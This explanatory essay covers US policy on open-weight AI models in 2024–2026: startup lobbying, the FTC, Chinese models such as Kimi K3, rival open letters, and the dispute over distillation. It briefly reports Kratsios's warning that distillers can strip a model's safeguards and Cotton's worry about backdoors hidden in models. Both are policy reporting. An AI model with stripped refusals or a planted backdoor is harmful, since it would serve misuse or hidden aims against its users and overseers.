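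NTIA kept the option of restricting some classes of model weights later. Such a restriction would apply only to open models, whereas Engine had asked for laws that apply equally regardless of openness.

The Trump White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and Engine sent comments in March 2025. Engine's *Startup News Digest 03/10/25* (2025) presented the group's new policy agenda as a response to the same request. Engine asked for compute, protection from liability, support for open-source development, easier access to government data, and a single set of national rules in place of differing state laws.

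The Action Plan shared much of the startup groups' reasoning. According to AGORA's copy, open models have "unique value for innovation" because startups can use them without depending on the provider of a closed model. The administration left each developer to decide whether to publish its models but promised a supportive environment. NTIA was to bring together companies and officials to encourage smaller businesses to use open models. To make compute easier to afford, the plan proposed a financial market where it could be traded like a commodity, for immediate or future delivery, so that startups could buy computing time as needed instead of signing long contracts. Many others also sent comments, so the similarity doesn't show that Engine persuaded the administration.

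Khan had presented open models and antitrust enforcement as parts of the same effort. The new administration embraced open models, but in its plan it ordered a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

The FTC also removed from its website *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, a staff post published in the summer of 2024. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, citing Wired, reported that it was one of at least three deleted posts on AI from Khan's time as chair. In *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said FTC staff had written that open-weight models could drive competition and reduce costs, but had also described risks. Jung agreed with them about the benefits.

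We can infer little about policy from the deletion, because the post had no legal force and the same administration had praised open models in its Action Plan. But the deletion removed one of the few public statements in which the agency that enforces competition law had weighed the benefits of open weights against their dangers.

In July 2026 the FTC was taking comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI output and whether federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Engine complained in its *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026) that the proposal "muddies the water" and would make it harder for startups without their own lawyers to tell what the law required.

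## The 2026 campaigns over Chinese open models and distillation

When Engine and Lina Khan argued in 2024 that open-weight models help startups, Meta was the best-known company publishing such models. By the summer of 2026, the strongest open-weight models came from China. Founders looking for a cheap alternative to a closed American model often chose a Chinese one, and startup groups were defending access to models from companies that the US government accused of copying American work.

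### Kimi K3 and the companies that use Chinese models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's API cost a third as much as Fable 5's.

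Few startups could run K3 themselves. Even at half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, too much for two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Most startups would pay a hosting company or Moonshot for each request. Those that use an American hosting company need not send their data to China.

The figures on reliance come from platforms where people share models, so they measure startups' use only indirectly. Chinese state media outlet Xinhua cited Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. But downloads come from all over the world, and many come from hobbyists or from software that fetches the same file repeatedly. Xinhua also cited Hugging Face data from March 2026 showing that users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Variant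 counts are a closer measure of startups' use, since people often make a variant by fine-tuning a model for some use, but they leave out companies that keep their fine-tuned models private.

Large companies use Chinese models too. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese open-weight models for routine analytics because they are much cheaper.

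American policy may also have pushed some buyers toward Chinese open models. In June, the government's export control directives led Anthropic to take two new models offline for almost three weeks. In an August letter, a group of senators wrote that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### The Little Tech Association's letter

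In July almost 200 companies, including Y Combinator and the privacy firm Proton, wrote through the newly formed Little Tech Association to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, which draws on Politico's report, the companies mainly wanted leading American open-weight models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open ...".

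The companies asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, or "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", as the association's executive director, Harry Godfrey, put it. "Targeted" could describe very different policies. A rule against Chinese models in weapons systems would qualify, but so would sanctions on Moonshot alone, which could leave startups without the model they wanted to keep.

Suhail Doshi, a member of the association and founder of the startup Particle, predicted that under a ban "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. He added, "It's great for Anthropic. We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic." These predictions partly conflict, because companies would have to survive the ban to become Anthropic's customers.

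Which of them comes true for a given startup depends on how much of its revenue it spends on models. At Xinhua's price ratio, a startup that spends 10 percent of its revenue on K3 would have to spend 30 percent on Fable 5, which it might survive. A startup that spends 40 percent on K3 would need to spend 120 percent on Fable 5, so it would have to raise its prices, find a cheaper model or close.

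Cheaper American models existed. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) listed open-weight models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief, but described the American effort as in its early days. Doshi's "hundreds" is therefore a guess based on the assumption that none of these models would be adequate.

His claim about who would gain had stronger support. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that banning American businesses from using these models "would protect US AI companies from competition", though he said that this had never been his goal and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

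The startups were campaigning against a ban, but a White House official told reporters that talk of one was "baseless speculation" and that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent openly threatened a narrower measure, saying that the government could sanction companies that steal American intellectual property. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that officials had weighed sanctions on Chinese labs.

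### The open letter of 24 July

Larger companies ran their own campaign. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version of an open letter to policymakers. Its 25 signatories include Y Combinator, a16z, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text but many more signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Simon Willison counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August and wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" the letter. Engine is not on either list.

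The signatories argued that when many organisations can build on advanced models, they compete in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, which lowers costs. They also argued that customers can avoid getting locked into one supplier and can use a small, cheap model for easy tasks. Engine and Khan had made similar arguments in 2024, using the same analogy with open-source software. Neither they nor the signatories supported these arguments with measurements.

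Unlike the startups' letter, the open letter never mentions China. It warns against "premature restrictions on open models" in general, so a company could sign it without defending Moonshot. It doesn't mention antitrust enforcement either. Two years earlier, Tan had asked Washington for "forceful remedies" against the largest technology firms, several of which now joined Y Combinator in signing a letter on competition.

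The letter's signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once it has released them and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find flaws in an open model. Amodei accepted much of the letter, including the claim that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against one takes years. He wanted models tested before release to settle the question.

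Most of the signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers, and Y Combinator and a16z own shares in companies that buy AI. The letter also asks the government to expand startups' access to compute, which would bring Nvidia and the cloud companies more business. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay from the investor Foundation Capital, describes the division well. It says a few labs sell the model as their product, but for everyone else it is "a cost, a complement, or a building block". Startups share Nvidia's interest in cheap models but not its interest in expensive chips.

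OpenAI's position is harder to determine, since it sells closed models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described it as siding with Anthropic. The next day its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026), and by 27 July OpenAI had signed the letter. Foundation Capital suspected that OpenAI was privately pursuing the opposite aim while publicly supporting the letter, which would do it little harm.

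### Distillation and Tan's answer

The letter ends with a defence of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose the insurance startup from the earlier sections sends 50,000 old claims to a closed model, saves the replies and fine-tunes a small open-weight model on them. The founders never see the closed model's weights, but they get a cheaper model that imitates it on insurance claims. Developers also use strong models to judge a weaker model's answers during training, and the Institute for Law & AI counts this as distillation in the broader sense the term has today.

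Distillation is common. Anthropic acknowledged in a blog post that the leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller ones for customers. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher on open models, quotes the post in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

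The US government objects to Chinese companies distilling closed developers' models on a large scale and against those developers' terms. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on the practice. They called distillation a legitimate technique in itself but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described this as the core of those companies' strategy.

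Some details in the advisory make that last claim hard to accept as it stands. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as its sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1, one of the models it supposedly trained this way, in January 2025. It could not have trained the original R1 on those two models' outputs, though later versions of R1 may explain the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for free.

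The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 appears to be one of the models Anthropic had to take offline in June. If so, the public could use it for only about three weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Three weeks is long enough to collect answers for a final round of training, but training a model of K3's size takes months, so older American models and Moonshot's own work probably account for much more of what K3 can do. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a distillation campaign adds.

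CNBC and TechCrunch reported on 11 September 2026 that Garry Tan had said he "would do nothing" about distillation. He suggested an "American distillation regime" and said he feared a single dominant company. He had described the same fear in 2024, but his position was more lenient than the letter Y Combinator had signed seven weeks earlier. Its signatories had called unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it.

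*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, outlines how American open-weight developers might be allowed to distil closed American models. According to the essay, American labs build the best models, some of that ability passes into Chinese open-weight models, and American companies then depend on those. If American open-weight developers could distil the closed models too, the ability would not have to come through Chinese models. Sequoia left open who would qualify, how far behind the newest models they would have to stay, what they would pay and which abilities would remain off limits.

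### Theft, safeguards and dependence

Tan's critics object to three different things, and his argument does not answer them equally well.

Critics call distillation theft because it lets companies benefit from research that someone else paid for. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios made this complaint in an April memo, writing that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A "do nothing" policy doesn't address this complaint. A fee system could compensate closed developers for copying by American companies, but Chinese companies would have no reason to join while they could keep copying without paying. Sequoia replies that the leading labs trained their own models on other people's openly available data. This may weaken the labs' moral claim, but it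 doesn't reduce their losses.

Others who want the government to stay out expect the labs to protect themselves. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic should try to protect its intellectual property but shouldn't ask the government to "cement their position". Semafor reported that Brockman called distillation ultimately a technical question. These defenses could also hurt startups. The security agencies advised labs to subtly alter answers to customers they suspect of malicious distillation. If a lab suspected the insurance startup because of its 50,000 claims, the founders might get worse replies without knowing why.

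Kratsios also warned that distillers can strip out a model's safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A developer that trains on a closed model's useful answers doesn't have to copy its refusals. Tan's fear of a dominant company doesn't bear on this risk, and an American regime would reduce it only if it came with safety conditions. Amodei pointed out that a ban on business use wouldn't help, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from startups. He conceded that this would work only if China took part.

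Tan's strongest argument is about dependence on Chinese models. Senator Tom Cotton, in a letter published by his office, urged the United States to build up open models to rival China's. An American distillation regime might produce those models faster than starting from nothing. If Moonshot stopped publishing new weights, companies could still use the ones they have, but Lambert wrote that products built on open models rely on those models continuing to improve. Cotton also worried about backdoors, hidden behaviour that a developer could build into a model. American models distilled directly from other American models would involve no Chinese developer.

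### Who pays for the next model

Distillation can lower prices only as long as somebody trains a model worth copying. According to an estimate in a Palladium essay, research and training can make up more than half of a major lab's compute costs, and serving customers makes up the rest. If the split is even, a lab that spends $1 serving a customer must charge at least $2 to cover its compute. A company hosting a free model of similar efficiency can charge a little over $1.

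A lab can still earn back its costs if customers pay more for the best model and copies take long enough to arrive. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model and makes $150 million a month from it until a good copy appears, then almost nothing. If the copy arrives after three months, the lab will have made $450 million, less than half of what it spent. If it arrives after nine months, the lab will have made $1.35 billion, enough to pay for another model. Real revenue would fall more gradually, since companies such as DoorDash keep paying American providers for sensitive work. But Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

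Distillation probably weakens the incentive to train leading models, though by how much is uncertain. According to Amodei, distillation does not let the copier equal or overtake the original, so it puts pressure on a dominant company's prices without producing a rival that could replace it. If that pressure drove weaker labs out of frontier training, the richest lab could end up alone there, which is the outcome Tan fears. Whether a distillation regime helped or reduced competition would depend largely on the delay and the fee, which Sequoia left for later debate.

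### US policy in early December 2026

The Defense Department had already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and some other agencies had blocked it on their own systems. In its letter, Senator Tom Cotton's office proposed extending these bans to more Chinese models and to contractors across the whole government.

Together with Cotton's call for American open models, this broadly resembles what the Little Tech Association had asked for in July. But the effects could reach further than the wording suggests. Some health insurers process Medicare claims for the government, and one of them might tell all its software suppliers to avoid Chinese models, including a three-person startup that never deals with a federal agency.

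In early December the wider ban was still a proposal. Private companies outside defence work could still download Chinese models and build on them.
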